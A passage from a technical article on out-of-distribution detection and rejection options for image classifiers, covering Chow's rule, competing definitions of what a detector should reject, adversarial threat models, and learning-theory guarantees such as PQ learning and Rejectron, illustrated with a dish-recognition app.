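If the dish classifier abstains, the app asks the customer to type the dish's name. The owners consider this a fifth as bad as a wrong label, so c = 0.2, and the classifier should answer only when its top probability is at least 80%. For a soup that is ramen with probability 0.6, answering "ramen" has an expected loss of 0.4, while abstaining has a loss of 0.2. With ten classes, the top probability is always at least 10%, so abstaining would never be better than answering if c were 0.9 or more.

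Owners who would rather fix the coverage than name a cost can use the same ranking by r(x) with a different cut-off.

Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are correct. According to the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), the rule is not appropriate when developers estimate confidence scores from data, because those estimates are inexact. If the network assigns 90% confidence to photographs that it classifies correctly only 75% of the time, the rule accepts its predictions at an expected loss of 0.25, even though the loss for abstaining is only 0.2.

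### The optimal rule when some inputs are OOD

A service that receives both difficult dishes and selfies has two reasons to abstain. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) extends Chow's argument to this case. Let π be the share of OOD inputs, and let p_I(x) and p_O(x) be the densities of ID and OOD inputs at x, which measure how concentrated each kind is around x. Rejecting an ID input incurs a loss of c, as before. Answering an OOD input incurs a loss of d, and rejecting it incurs no loss.

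ID inputs contribute (1 − π)p_I(x) to the density at x, and OOD inputs contribute πp_O(x). The two actions have these expected costs, up to a common factor:

answer: (1 − π) p_I(x) r(x) + π p_O(x) d

reject: (1 − π) p_I(x) c

Rejecting is cheaper when the first line exceeds the second. Dividing both by (1 − π)p_I(x), and writing g(x) for the density ratio p_O(x)/p_I(x), gives the optimal rule. Reject x when

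r(x) + d · (π / (1 − π)) · g(x) > c

The detector should also reject any x at which p_I(x) is zero. The product of π/(1 − π) and g(x) is the odds that x is OOD, so the rule adds r(x), the risk of a mistake on an ID input, to the cost-weighted odds that x is OOD. The sum is high for inputs that the detector should reject, so its negative can serve as a detection score. If there are no OOD inputs, π is 0 and the rule reduces to Chow's rule. If mistakes on ID inputs carry no weight, r(x) drops out and the detector should use the density ratio alone.

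*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* derives a rule of the same form and describes it as a confidence threshold that varies from input to input. The more likely an input is to be OOD, the more confident the classifier must be before it answers.

Suppose 2% of uploads are OOD, so that π/(1 − π) = 1/49. Let c = 0.2 and d = 1, so that labelling a selfie as food is as bad as confusing pho with ramen.

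| Photograph | r(x) | g(x) | Odds of being OOD | Sum | Cheaper action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a soup seen from an odd angle | 0.15 | 4.90 | 0.10 | 0.25 | reject |
| B: a familiar view of a noodle soup | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.19 | answer |
| C: a pizza on an unusual plate | 0.02 | 7.35 | 0.15 | 0.17 | answer |

Photograph A's conditional risk and OOD odds are both below 0.2, the loss for abstaining on a dish, so a detector that compares only one of them with that loss will wrongly accept A. Among 1,100 photographs like A, about 1,000 are dishes and 100 are not. Answering all of them produces 150 mistakes on dishes and 100 on other things, for a total loss of 250. Rejecting all of them incurs a loss of 0.2 for each of the 1,000 dishes, or 200.

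Moving the cut-off doesn't help, because a cut-off on r(x) strict enough to reject A also rejects B, and a cut-off on g(x) strict enough to reject A also rejects C.

Franc and colleagues found the same effect on synthetic data. They required each method to accept at least 70% of ID inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs, then measured the error rate on the accepted ID inputs. The density ratio alone gave 15.7%, the best combination gave 13.3%, and the conditional risk alone could not meet the requirement.

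The costs are hard to specify in practice, and π is usually unknown and may drift. In *SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024), developers instead choose a minimum share of ID inputs to accept and a weight α between 0 and 1 for accepting OOD inputs. The optimal rule is again a threshold on r(x) plus a multiple of g(x). The multiple is α/(1 − α) times the required share, which doesn't depend on π. For example, it is 0.95 when α = 0.5 and the required share is 95%. Developers still need p_O, and an ordinary training set contains no information about it.

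Many detectors use the classifier's uncertainty as a substitute for both quantities. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that being unsure which known label is right differs from being unsure whether any of them is. The dish classifier can be nearly certain that a selfie is ramen. Classifiers are also uncertain about ImageNet photographs that show several known objects, even though these come from P. Uncertainty-based detectors distinguished these photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%.

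### Rejecting whatever is unfamiliar

The argument for the distribution target is that a test set measures error only on the distribution it samples. The dish classifier has a 5% error rate on photographs from P, and nobody has measured its error rate on other inputs. A detector that rejects those inputs limits the classifier to conditions where its owners have evidence of its accuracy.

The detector can also do this without using the classifier. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built such a check for a network that finds runways in images from landing aircraft. They measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and quantity of edges, and rejected any image with a value at the extremes of the range seen in training.

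P has no clear boundary. Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in three steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Nothing in the images shows at which step they stopped being ID. Guérin and colleagues argue that only the training examples are indisputably ID. Rejecting inputs because they fall outside P can also discard many correct predictions. A detector that rejected every image at the first step would discard about four correct predictions for each error it prevented.

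Li and colleagues add that the distribution target conflicts with good classifier design. Developers want a network's predictions to stay the same when lighting or position changes, but the more stable the predictions are, the harder it is to detect the change from them. Averly and Chao, in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, measured something close to this on ImageNet-R, a set of known objects in other visual styles. A standard network labelled 36.2% of the images correctly, and the softmax baseline had an FPR95 of 71.6% when the images were counted as OOD, as the distribution target requires. A network from the CLIP family, which learned from a much more varied collection of images, labelled 60.6% correctly, but the baseline detected the images less well, with an FPR95 of 92.3%. Li and colleagues conclude that developers have to choose between generalising to such images and detecting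 them.

### Rejecting only new classes

Images of new classes are the only inputs that the classifier cannot label correctly. Whether an image belongs to a new class also doesn't change when the classifier is retrained on the same classes. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky defend rejecting only new classes mainly for systems that keep learning, whose developers want to find new categories and collect examples of them. The owners of the dish classifier, for example, might use such a detector to decide which dish to add next, and blurred photos of ramen among the rejected images would get in their way.

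Ordinary tests of whether a detector rejects new classes contain no covariate-shifted images, so a detector is not penalized for rejecting every dark photograph. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) therefore proposed adding such images to the test and counting them as in-distribution (ID). Full-spectrum detection means rejecting new classes while tolerating covariate shift. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier learns to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays from a single image bank in the Valencia region of Spain. The detector should accept chest X-rays from a hospital in Hannover, but reject X-rays of other bones and CT scans of COVID-19 patients.

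*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) adopts the same convention, so a detector should not reject a blurry photo of a dog if dogs are a training class. Current detectors perform much worse on the benchmark's full-spectrum task, which includes such shifted inputs. The paper's formal definition fits the convention poorly, because it counts a distribution as OOD if nearly all of its probability lies where the ID distribution has almost none. Read literally, that includes drawings of dogs when the training set contains only photographs.

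The boundary of a class can be as hard to define as the boundary of P. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky point out that a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles may have learned to separate animals from vehicles. A cat could then count as either a new class or an unusual member of a known one. Even with ImageNet's labels, they spent 20 hours choosing 637 classes that people could tell apart from the known ones, and removed pairs such as viola and violin.

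Training on known classes also does little to teach a network the features that distinguish new ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. A detector that measured distances between the network's internal features separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance.

Studies differ on whether detectors respond more to covariate shift, such as a change of style, or to new classes. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky compared images at similar visual distances from the training set, and found that Energy, ViM and ReAct detected changes of style better than new classes. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) graded subsets of a larger version of ImageNet by both kinds of shift, and found most detectors more sensitive to new classes. The two results may be compatible, because changes of style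 and changes of class can't be measured in a common unit. In both studies, covariate shift interfered with the detection of new classes.

A detector that met the full-spectrum target perfectly could still accept many inputs that the classifier mislabels. Averly and Chao tested a standard network that labelled only 24.1% of sketches of known objects correctly, so accepting all the sketches would give about three wrong answers for every right one.

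### Rejecting the classifier's mistakes

Averly and Chao propose to settle the dispute over whether a detector should reject covariate-shifted images by judging each image separately. In model-specific OOD detection, an image is labeled +1 if the deployed classifier classifies it correctly and −1 if not, and the detector predicts that label. It should accept correctly classified images, whether ordinary or covariate-shifted, and reject misclassified images and all images of new classes.

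Each competing convention then amounts to an assumption about the classifier. Rejecting all covariate-shifted images would be right if the classifier labelled every ID image correctly and every shifted image incorrectly. Accepting them, as full-spectrum detection does, would be right if the classifier labelled every image of both kinds correctly. Real classifiers fall between these extremes, and their accuracy on shifted images varies widely. On one deliberately difficult collection, the standard network labelled none of the images correctly, while the largest CLIP network tested labelled 70.7% correctly.

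Guérin and colleagues argue on safety grounds that the detector should reject inputs the classifier gets wrong, because wrong answers harm users and unfamiliar images by themselves do not. They regard OOD detection as a stand-in for detecting these errors, and see little reason to evaluate a stand-in when developers with labelled test images can count the errors directly.

That argument is strong if the only possible response is to withhold an answer, but weaker if the response depends on the cause. A dark photograph should be retaken, a soup that could be pho or ramen needs a person's judgement, and a dish outside the classifier's existing classes needs a new class. A detector built to the error target raises the same alarm for all three, and developers have to reconsider its decisions whenever they replace the classifier.

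Dario and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote the 2022 paper, now treat the targets as complementary. Their runway system runs three checks in series. The first uses the aircraft's other sensors to test whether its position and angle are within the range the system was designed for. The second compares the image with the training images, and the third looks for signs of error inside the network after it has processed the image. They keep the checks separate because they can't tell from an alarm inside the network whether the image was foreign or the network made an error on an ordinary one.

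The check on operating conditions is still needed because an image can resemble the training data and yet be one the system was never meant to handle. Of the 12,212 training images in the public dataset the study used, only 7,868 (about 64%) met the study's specified conditions for landing.

### What to demand under attack

An adversary adds a further choice, because the detector's verdict now has to hold for every version of an input that the adversary could send. Let s be the detection score, t the threshold, and A(x) the set of inputs into which the threat model allows the adversary to turn x. Developers can make three demands:

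- **Disguised OOD inputs stay rejected.** If x is OOD, then s(x′) < t for every x′ in A(x).
- **Altered ID inputs stay accepted.** If x is ID, then s(x′) ≥ t for every x′ in A(x).
- **Altered ID inputs cause no undetected error.** If x is ID with label y, then for every x′ in A(x), either f(x′) = y or s(x′) < t.

The user who wants to display a betting advertisement targets the requirement that the detector reject disguised OOD inputs. Someone who tampers with a rival restaurant's photographs so that the service refuses them targets the requirement that the detector accept altered ID inputs. A restaurant that alters a picture of pho until the classifier calls it ramen targets the requirement that no error go undetected.

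A detector could satisfy two of these demands by rejecting every input, so they mean little without a limit on false alarms for unaltered photographs. If the detector must accept every altered ID dish and let no error through, the classifier has to label all of those dishes correctly, and the detector contributes nothing on them. If the detector doesn't have to accept every altered dish, it may reject some that the classifier would have labelled correctly.

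Researchers' terminology can hide which inputs they expect a detector to reject. Guérin and colleagues count images altered by an attack as OOD, whereas Dario and colleagues count successful attacks as errors on ID inputs. If an attack fails and the classifier still gives the right label, a detector that rejects the image is correct under the first convention but raises a false alarm under the second.

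For some threat models, no detector can both reject every disguised OOD input and accept every altered ID input. If the adversary may change each colour value by up to ε, and an OOD image and an ID image differ by at most 2ε at every value, the adversary can turn both into the image halfway between them, which the detector would have to both accept and reject. At ε = 8/255, a selfie and a bowl of ramen will rarely be that close. The conflict arises easily if the adversary may paste anything over the picture, because a betting advertisement with noodles pasted over it can be the same image as a bowl of ramen with the betting site's name pasted across it.

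## What can be guaranteed in each setting

Mathematical guarantees on how often a detector may fail exist in every setting, but each setting requires different information. In the i.i.d. setting, labelled examples from P are enough. The shift setting also requires a sample of the shifted inputs or an assumption about them. Against an adversary, developers need either the complete batch of inputs or the correct labels soon after each answer.

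### The i.i.d. benchmark

A test set measures the error of one finished classifier. Learning theory bounds the error before any testing, so its bound must hold for whichever classifier the training procedure produces. The bound depends on how flexible the available classifiers are, which theorists measure by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension.

Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, give the standard definition of VC dimension for yes-or-no classifiers. A class of classifiers shatters a set of inputs if, for every possible labelling of the set, some classifier in the class produces it. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, the classifiers that output "yes" inside one interval of the number line and "no" outside it have VC dimension 2. They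 shatter any two points but no three, because an interval that contains the two outer points also contains the middle one.

Suppose some rule in the class labels every input correctly, an assumption called realizability. Then, with high probability, any classifier in the class that fits all n training labels has an error rate of order d/n on new inputs from P, ignoring logarithmic factors. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, prove a version with explicit constants, which bounds the average loss without shift by 2d log₂(3n)/n. For d = 10 and n = 100,000, the bound is 0.36%.

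This benchmark includes no inputs from outside P. Conformal methods can guarantee a limit on the false alarm rate, and some can do so even with contaminated samples. But guaranteeing a limit on missed detections requires knowing something about the OOD inputs.

### Learning from ID data alone

Many detectors learn only from ID data. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied when such a detector can have a guarantee. They consider a set of pairs, each with one ID distribution and one OOD distribution. The algorithm receives n labelled ID examples and must produce a classifier with an extra label, "OOD". Detection is learnable if, as n grows, the classifier's expected loss approaches the lowest loss achievable in its hypothesis class, at a rate that holds for every pair in the set.

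Let π be the share of OOD inputs in use, and let R_in and R_out be a classifier's average losses on ID and OOD inputs. Its overall loss is (1 − π)R_in + πR_out. The training data contain no information about π, so the algorithm produces the same classifier whatever π is, and a plot of its loss against π is a straight line. It can therefore approach the best possible loss for every π only if that also follows a straight line:

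min R_π = (1 − π) min R_in + π min R_out

Fang and colleagues' linear condition requires a single classifier to be nearly the best on both ID and OOD inputs.

Overlap between the two distributions can violate the linear condition. Suppose the OOD photographs show an eleventh dish, and 40% of them look the same as a view of a noodle soup that makes up 10% of ID photographs. Every other photograph is easy to judge. A detector that accepts this view misses 40% of the OOD inputs, and one that rejects it raises false alarms on 10% of the ID inputs. Accepting is better when π is below 20% and worse when it is above, but the owners know neither π nor the 40% figure. Accepting everything would give zero detection loss on ID inputs, and rejecting everything would give zero loss on OOD inputs. The linear condition would therefore require a detector with no loss on either, which the overlap makes impossible.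 Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is not learnable over the set of all pairs of distributions, except with trivial classes of detectors.

Detection can be unlearnable even without overlap. For fully connected neural networks, and for detectors that threshold their softmax scores, Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable over all non-overlapping pairs only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs meet that requirement, since each pixel has finitely many values. But the result applies as n grows without limit, and the number of possible photographs is far larger than the size of any dataset.

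"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" proves a positive result for bounded inputs and a finite set of possible ID distributions. In this setting, detection is learnable exactly when, for each ID distribution, a single detector is nearly optimal against every OOD distribution that might accompany it. Developers therefore have to assume a limited range of OOD inputs, because no algorithm will work for all of them.

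Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability from uniform to non-uniform. Uniform learnability requires one number of examples, fixed in advance, that gives the required accuracy for every pair in the set. Non-uniform learnability lets this number vary between pairs, as long as the algorithm always stops with the required accuracy. The relaxed definition makes detection possible under several assumptions that had seemed too weak.

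| Assumption about ID and OOD inputs | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| They do not overlap | no | no |
| A gap wider than a known distance τ separates them | yes | if the ID inputs lie within a known distance of each other |
| They do not overlap, and the density of one of them changes only gradually | yes | if the ID inputs lie within a known distance of each other |
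| They do not overlap, and the ID inputs fill a convex region in two or more dimensions | no | no |
| As in the previous row, and the ID distribution has a density | yes | no |

The algorithm for the second row draws a ball of radius τ around each training input, accepts every input inside a ball and rejects the rest. No OOD input can be in a ball, so the algorithm never misses one, and false alarms become rarer as the balls cover more of the ID region. Covering that region can take a very large number of examples. If the ID inputs fill a cube of width 10τ in twenty dimensions, comparing volumes shows that covering it takes more than 10²⁰ examples.

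The result in the first row disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Garov and Chaudhuri use detectors that accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. If the ID inputs are spread over the interval and all OOD inputs fall on the rejected number, no finite ID sample will identify that number. They also show that no algorithm can guarantee an expected loss below π(1 − π) over all non-overlapping pairs of ID and OOD distributions. When 2% of inputs are OOD, this bound is 1.96%, while a detector that accepts every input has a loss of 2%.

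A gap between ID and OOD inputs is plausible for dishes and selfies, but less plausible for ramen and a noodle soup outside the training classes. Fang and colleagues note that ID and OOD data may overlap in near-OOD tasks, and that detection may then not be learnable. The classifier's owners cannot confirm a gap from the ID data alone, because the assumption is partly about inputs they have not seen.

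### PQ learning

Owners who don't want to assume a gap can collect unlabelled inputs from Q instead. In PQ learning, which Goldwasser and colleagues introduced, P and Q may be any two distributions. A single rule f gives the correct labels under both, and f belongs to a known class of VC dimension d. The algorithm receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled examples from Q. It produces a classifier h and a set S of inputs to accept. Two rates measure its performance:

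rej_P = the probability that an input from P is outside S

err_Q = the probability that an input from Q is in S and h mislabels it

An algorithm PQ-learns the class if, given enough examples, rej_P + err_Q is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for every P, every Q and every f in the class.

The guarantee limits rejections on P, even though the classifier will be used on Q, because no fixed limit on rejections under Q can hold for every Q. If every input from Q is foreign, the detector may have to reject them all. The limit on rej_P, the false alarm rate, still prevents an algorithm from avoiding all mistakes by rejecting everything.

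It also implies a limit on rejections under Q that grows with the size of the shift:

rej_Q ≤ rej_P + TV(P, Q)

TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all inputs. It is 0 when the distributions are the same and 1 when they do not overlap. The inequality holds because we can sample from Q by drawing an input from P and replacing it with probability TV. The detector can reject the result only if it would have rejected the original input or if that input was replaced. If 2% of uploads are selfies and the rest still follow P, TV is at most 2%. A detector that rejects 10% of inputs from P then rejects at most 12% of uploads.

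The bound is useless when a new camera alters every photograph so much that TV is close to 1. A second bound applies to milder shifts. Inputs that are at most Λ times as common under Q as under P add at most Λ · rej_P to the rejection rate under Q. For example, if no photograph becomes more than twice as common in winter, a false alarm rate of 10% can rise to at most 20%.

The error rate err_Q measures mistakes as a share of all inputs from Q, including rejected ones. If err_Q is 20% and the detector rejects 75% of inputs, four out of five answers on the remaining 25% may be wrong.

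### Rejectron on an interval

Rejectron, an algorithm by Goldwasser and colleagues, rejects test inputs on which classifiers that fit the training data disagree, provided they disagree on enough of the test inputs. Suppose a classifier has to recognise spoiled soup from its colour, a number from 0 to 100. Spoiled soups occupy a single unknown interval on this scale. The 11 training soups have colours 0, 10, 20, ..., 100, and none is spoiled. The test batch contains 20 unlabelled soups. Twelve have colours between 43 and 47, and the other eight lie in eight different gaps between neighbouring training colours. The tolerance ε is 10% of the test batch, or two soups.

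1. Rejectron trains h on the labelled examples. Here, h answers "not spoiled" for every colour.
2. It searches the class for a rival that agrees with h on all training examples but disagrees with it on as many accepted test inputs as possible. The best rival answers "spoiled" from 43 to 47 and disagrees with h on 12 of the 20 soups, or 60%.
3. Because 60% is more than ε, Rejectron rejects every colour on which h and the rival disagree.
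4. It searches again. Any other rival's interval has to fit between two training colours, where it covers at most one accepted soup, or 5%. This is less than ε, so Rejectron stops.

The final classifier rejects the cluster and labels the other eight soups "not spoiled". It makes no mistakes if the cluster was spoiled, and at most one if the spoiled interval lies in another gap.

The same reasoning proves the limit on errors in general. The true rule f agrees with h on all training examples, so f is always an eligible rival. If the accepted inputs that h mislabelled made up more than a fraction ε of the batch, f would disagree with h on those inputs, and Rejectron could not have stopped.

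Rejectron's false alarms are limited because it never rejects a training example. A region that contains none of the n training examples is unlikely to contain much of P, unless the algorithm could choose it from a very rich collection of shapes. Each round rejects more than a share ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds, which limits how complicated the rejected region can be. A smaller ε allows fewer errors but more rounds, and so more false alarms. Up to logarithmic factors, the limit on errors is of order ε and the limit on false alarms is of order d/(nε). The two balance when ε is about √(d/n).

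Developers can find the rival by ordinary training. They repeat every training example n + 1 times with the label that h gives it, and add each accepted test input once with the opposite label. The classifier with the fewest errors on this dataset is the best rival, because disagreeing with h on one training example adds n + 1 errors, more than it could avoid by disagreeing with h on every accepted test input.

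The analysis covers classifiers with two classes, but the dish classifier has ten. A variant called URejectron compares pairs of classifiers and uses no labels, so developers can combine it with a separately trained classifier for any number of classes. URejectron may reject more inputs than necessary.

### How strong the guarantee is

For Rejectron with its recommended tolerance ε*, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, err_Q is at most 2ε* and rej_P is at most ε*, where

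ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n

With d = 10, n = 100,000 and a failure probability δ of 5%, the first term is 0.0988 and the second is 0.0005. The guarantee therefore limits the error on Q to about 20% and the rejection rate on P to about 10%. Reducing these limits to 2% and 1% would require about 14 million labelled examples and as many unlabelled ones.

These limits hold for the worst possible P, Q and f, and actual rates may be much lower. But ten is a very small VC dimension, that of a linear classifier with nine input features. With 100,000 examples, the limit on errors exceeds 100% once d is above about 250, so the theorem gives no information about a deep network with a much larger VC dimension.

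A better algorithm could improve the constants and logarithmic factors, but not the square root. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for every d there are a class, a P and a Q for which every algorithm's expected rej_P + err_Q is at least a constant times √(d/n), however many unlabelled inputs it receives. Halving the limit takes about four times as many examples, compared with about twice as many in the i.i.d. setting. In the example, √(d/n) is 1% and d/n is 0.01%.

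Kalai and Kanade avoid the square root by guaranteeing something else. They assign each abstention a fixed cost c, as in Chow's rule, and bound the average loss on Q:

average loss ≤ c · TV(P, Q) + 2d log₂(3n)/n

With c = 0.2 and a total variation distance of 2%, the limit is 0.4% + 0.36%, or 0.76%. The algorithm considers every classifier that fits the training labels and chooses when to abstain to minimise its worst-case loss if any one of them were the true classifier. The lower bound doesn't apply because this loss includes both mistakes and abstentions on Q, while PQ learning limits rejections on P.

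### An adversary who chooses the whole batch

Rejectron also has a guarantee against an adversary who can change inputs by any amount, whereas certificates for small perturbations cover only changes up to a fixed size. The developers first train h, and then a batch of n inputs is drawn from P. The adversary, who knows the training data, f, h, the original batch and Rejectron's code, can replace any number of these inputs with any others. Rejectron then receives the altered batch and chooses S.

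With d = 10, n = 100,000 and a failure probability of 5%, accepted mistakes make up at most 5.9% of the altered batch, and S excludes at most 5.9% of the original one. The unaltered inputs that Rejectron rejects therefore also make up at most 5.9% of the batch. Because Rejectron is deterministic, the adversary can calculate in advance which S a given batch will produce. But any change to the batch can also change S, since Rejectron chooses S after seeing the altered batch.

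Without the unlabelled batch, no such guarantee is possible. In the soup example, the spoiled interval could lie in any of the ten gaps between training colours, and a detector that must choose S in advance has no basis for choosing among them. If it rejects all ten, it accepts almost nothing, but if it accepts the gap that contains the spoiled interval, the adversary can fill the batch with soups from that interval. A detector that receives the batch first can detect the cluster, even though each soup in it looks ordinary.

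Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on handwritten images of eight lower-case letters, found one misclassified image of each letter, and put 3,000 copies of each image in the test set, with one pixel changed slightly in each copy. SelectiveNet, a selective classifier that doesn't use the test inputs, failed on these copies. In another test, which included upper-case letters, it rejected mostly the upper-case letters and had an error rate of 0.81%. The simplest form of URejectron, which trains one model to distinguish training inputs from test inputs, had low error and few false alarms on both tests.

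When each abstention incurs a fixed loss c, Kalai and Kanade obtain a smaller limit in this setting too. The loss is at most c times the share of altered inputs, plus a term of order d/n. If spammers alter 1,000 of 100,000 inputs and c is 0.2, the limit is about 0.56% for d = 10.

The owners of the dish classifier can get such a guarantee only if they can wait for the batch. If the app labels photographs immediately, a nightly run can only withdraw answers customers have already seen.

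### Changed labels and new classes

PQ learning assumes that correct labels never change, so its guarantee no longer applies if the owners decide to count pho as ramen. The photographs look the same as before, so no algorithm can detect the change from unlabelled ones.

The guarantee doesn't cover an eleventh dish either, because err_Q is not defined for an input without a correct label. Rejectron may well accept such a dish, because it rejects an input only when plausible classifiers disagree on it, and they might all label the new dish "ramen".

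The owners could instead use the theory to decide whether a photograph shows a known dish. Every training example would then have the label "known". Goldwasser and colleagues mention this use of one-sided training data for anomaly detection. The owners would have to assume that a rule of small VC dimension separates known from unknown dishes. Even then, an error limit of 20% on Q would be useless if unknown dishes made up only 2% of uploads, because the detector could miss them all and still meet the limit.

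Realizability is a further assumption that usually fails in practice. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if the best available rule has an error rate of η under both distributions, no algorithm can guarantee that both the error on Q and the rejection rate on P are below √(η/8), however many examples it has. For η = 5%, this bound is about 7.9%.

When no perfect rule exists, guarantees include a term λ, the smallest sum of training and test error that any single rule in the class achieves. Developers generally can't estimate λ without test labels, and in the worst case no algorithm can avoid it. Earlier guarantees also added the training error of the best rule, but Stavropoulos (2026) shows in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* that this term is unnecessary. If the best rule has an error of 5% and there is no shift, λ is 10%, so the earlier guarantee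 allows a test error of about 15% and the new one about 10%.

### Rejecting a batch or single inputs

Rejectron relies on a procedure that finds the classifier with the fewest errors, which is computationally intractable for many simple classes. Researchers therefore studied a problem that looked easier, testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning). A TDS algorithm either rejects the whole test sample or returns a classifier whose error on Q is at most ε. When Q equals P, it must accept with high probability.

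Earlier TDS algorithms could reject a whole test set because of a tiny shift. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gives versions that tolerate moderate shifts. It also gives the first PQ algorithms for linear classifiers whose running time does not grow exponentially with the number of features, if the training inputs follow a Gaussian or similarly regular distribution.

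In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove that without assumptions about the training distribution, TDS learning is as hard as PQ learning. They show how to turn any TDS algorithm into one that accepts or rejects inputs individually.

If the TDS algorithm accepts, its classifier already meets the PQ requirement and no inputs need to be rejected. If it rejects, it has distinguished a sample of m inputs from Q from a sample of m inputs from P. Replacing the inputs from P with inputs from Q one at a time raises the probability of rejection from low to high over m replacements, so at least one replacement must raise it by an amount of order 1/m. That replacement gives a test that distinguishes single inputs from P and Q slightly better than chance.

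Klivans and colleagues combine many such weak tests to divide the inputs into regions. In some regions, the TDS algorithm accepts and its classifier labels the inputs. The final detector rejects regions where inputs from Q are far more common than inputs from P, so it raises few false alarms. In the remaining regions, inputs from Q are so rare that mistakes on them hardly matter.

The equivalence means that known obstacles to PQ learning also apply to TDS learning. For linear classifiers and arbitrary training distributions, a fast algorithm for either would solve a long-standing open problem that most researchers believe is intractable. Klivans and colleagues avoid this obstacle by letting the algorithm request labels for inputs it chooses before it receives the test set, which gives them a fast PQ algorithm for linear classifiers under any P and Q.

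Another way around the obstacle is to assume a well-behaved training distribution. In *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026) first fit a classifier to the training data. They then search for a polynomial in the input features whose average over inputs the classifier labels "yes" is much larger in the test sample than in the training data. If they find one, they reject every input labelled "yes" on which the polynomial exceeds a threshold. They do the same for inputs labelled "no", and repeat until no such polynomial remains. Each step removes a much larger share of the test inputs than of the training distribution, so false alarms remain rare.

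For classifiers that compare a quadratic polynomial with a threshold, the filtering algorithm's running time is polynomial in the number of features, whereas the best earlier PQ algorithm took exponential time. This result assumes that the training inputs are strings of binary features drawn uniformly at random, an assumption that photographs don't satisfy.

When no perfect rule exists, the error limit also depends strongly on the permitted false alarm rate η. The limit is λ_test + (λ_train + opt)/η + ε, where opt is the lowest training error in the class, and λ_train and λ_test are the two parts of λ. If opt, λ_train and λ_test are each 1% and η is 10%, the limit is 21% plus ε.

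### Hidden adversarial inputs in a stream

A service that answers each input as it arrives has no batch to inspect. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) introduced the adversarial injection model for this case. In each of T rounds, the input is either drawn fresh from P or injected by an adversary, and the algorithm never learns which. It predicts a label or abstains, and then receives the correct label. Mistakes always count against it, but abstentions count only on inputs from P. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) describes this as the online version of PQ learning.

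If the algorithm knows P exactly, it can limit both its mistakes and its abstentions on inputs from P. It keeps track of all classifiers that fit the labels so far, and measures the remaining uncertainty as the probability that they shatter fresh draws from P. For each new input, it calculates how much uncertainty each label would leave. If both would leave a lot, it abstains; otherwise it predicts the label that would leave more. Every mistake then removes a fixed fraction of the uncertainty. The original version limited mistakes to order d² log T, and Blanchard and colleagues reduced this to d log T with a measure that combines shattered sets of all sizes. For d = 10 and T = 100,000, their bound allows about 400 mistakes and, on average, at most two abstentions on inputs from P.

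An algorithm that doesn't know P can't match this. Edelman and Goel (2026) prove in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that, even for a class of VC dimension 1, an adversary can force any such algorithm to make on the order of √T errors in expectation. The adversary divides the stream into about √T blocks, each with its own distribution. One block, chosen at random, is drawn from P, and the rest are injected. Within each block, about one input in √T has the label "yes", and earlier blocks don't reveal which inputs those will be. Each abstention has about a 1/√T chance of falling on an input from P, which counts as an error, and each prediction has a similar chance of being wrong, so the expected number of errors over T rounds is about √T.

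*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) gave the first algorithm to cover every class of finite VC dimension d, with errors of order T^(3/4). Blanchard and colleagues reduced this to order √(dT) and proved a matching lower bound. For d = 10 and T = 100,000, √(dT) is 1,000, or 1% of the stream, before constant factors. Their algorithm can also trade mistakes for abstentions, making at most order T^α mistakes while abstaining on order dT^(1−α) inputs from P.

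That result holds against an oblivious adversary, who fixes all injections in advance. An adaptive adversary can react to the algorithm's answers, so the guarantees are weaker and cover fewer classes. For linear classifiers with p features, Blanchard and colleagues' bound includes a term of order p⁵ log⁵ T. If constants are ignored, this term exceeds the length of the stream at T = 100,000, even for p = 1. Montasser also allows an adaptive adversary to choose the labels, and compares the algorithm's mistakes with those of the best rule in the class. For linear classifiers and some neural networks, both the excess mistakes and the abstentions on inputs from P can be kept to order T^(2/3), up to factors that depend on the class.

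All these algorithms need correct labels. Blanchard and colleagues' example provides them: a processor predicts which branch of a program will run next, and the correct answer is soon available. They also treat a censored version, in which the label appears only if the algorithm makes a prediction. The dish app has the opposite problem, because it asks customers for the name of the dish only when the detector abstains. If a spammer's advertisement is classified as ramen, the algorithm receives no label to correct the mistake.

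## Choosing and fitting a detection score

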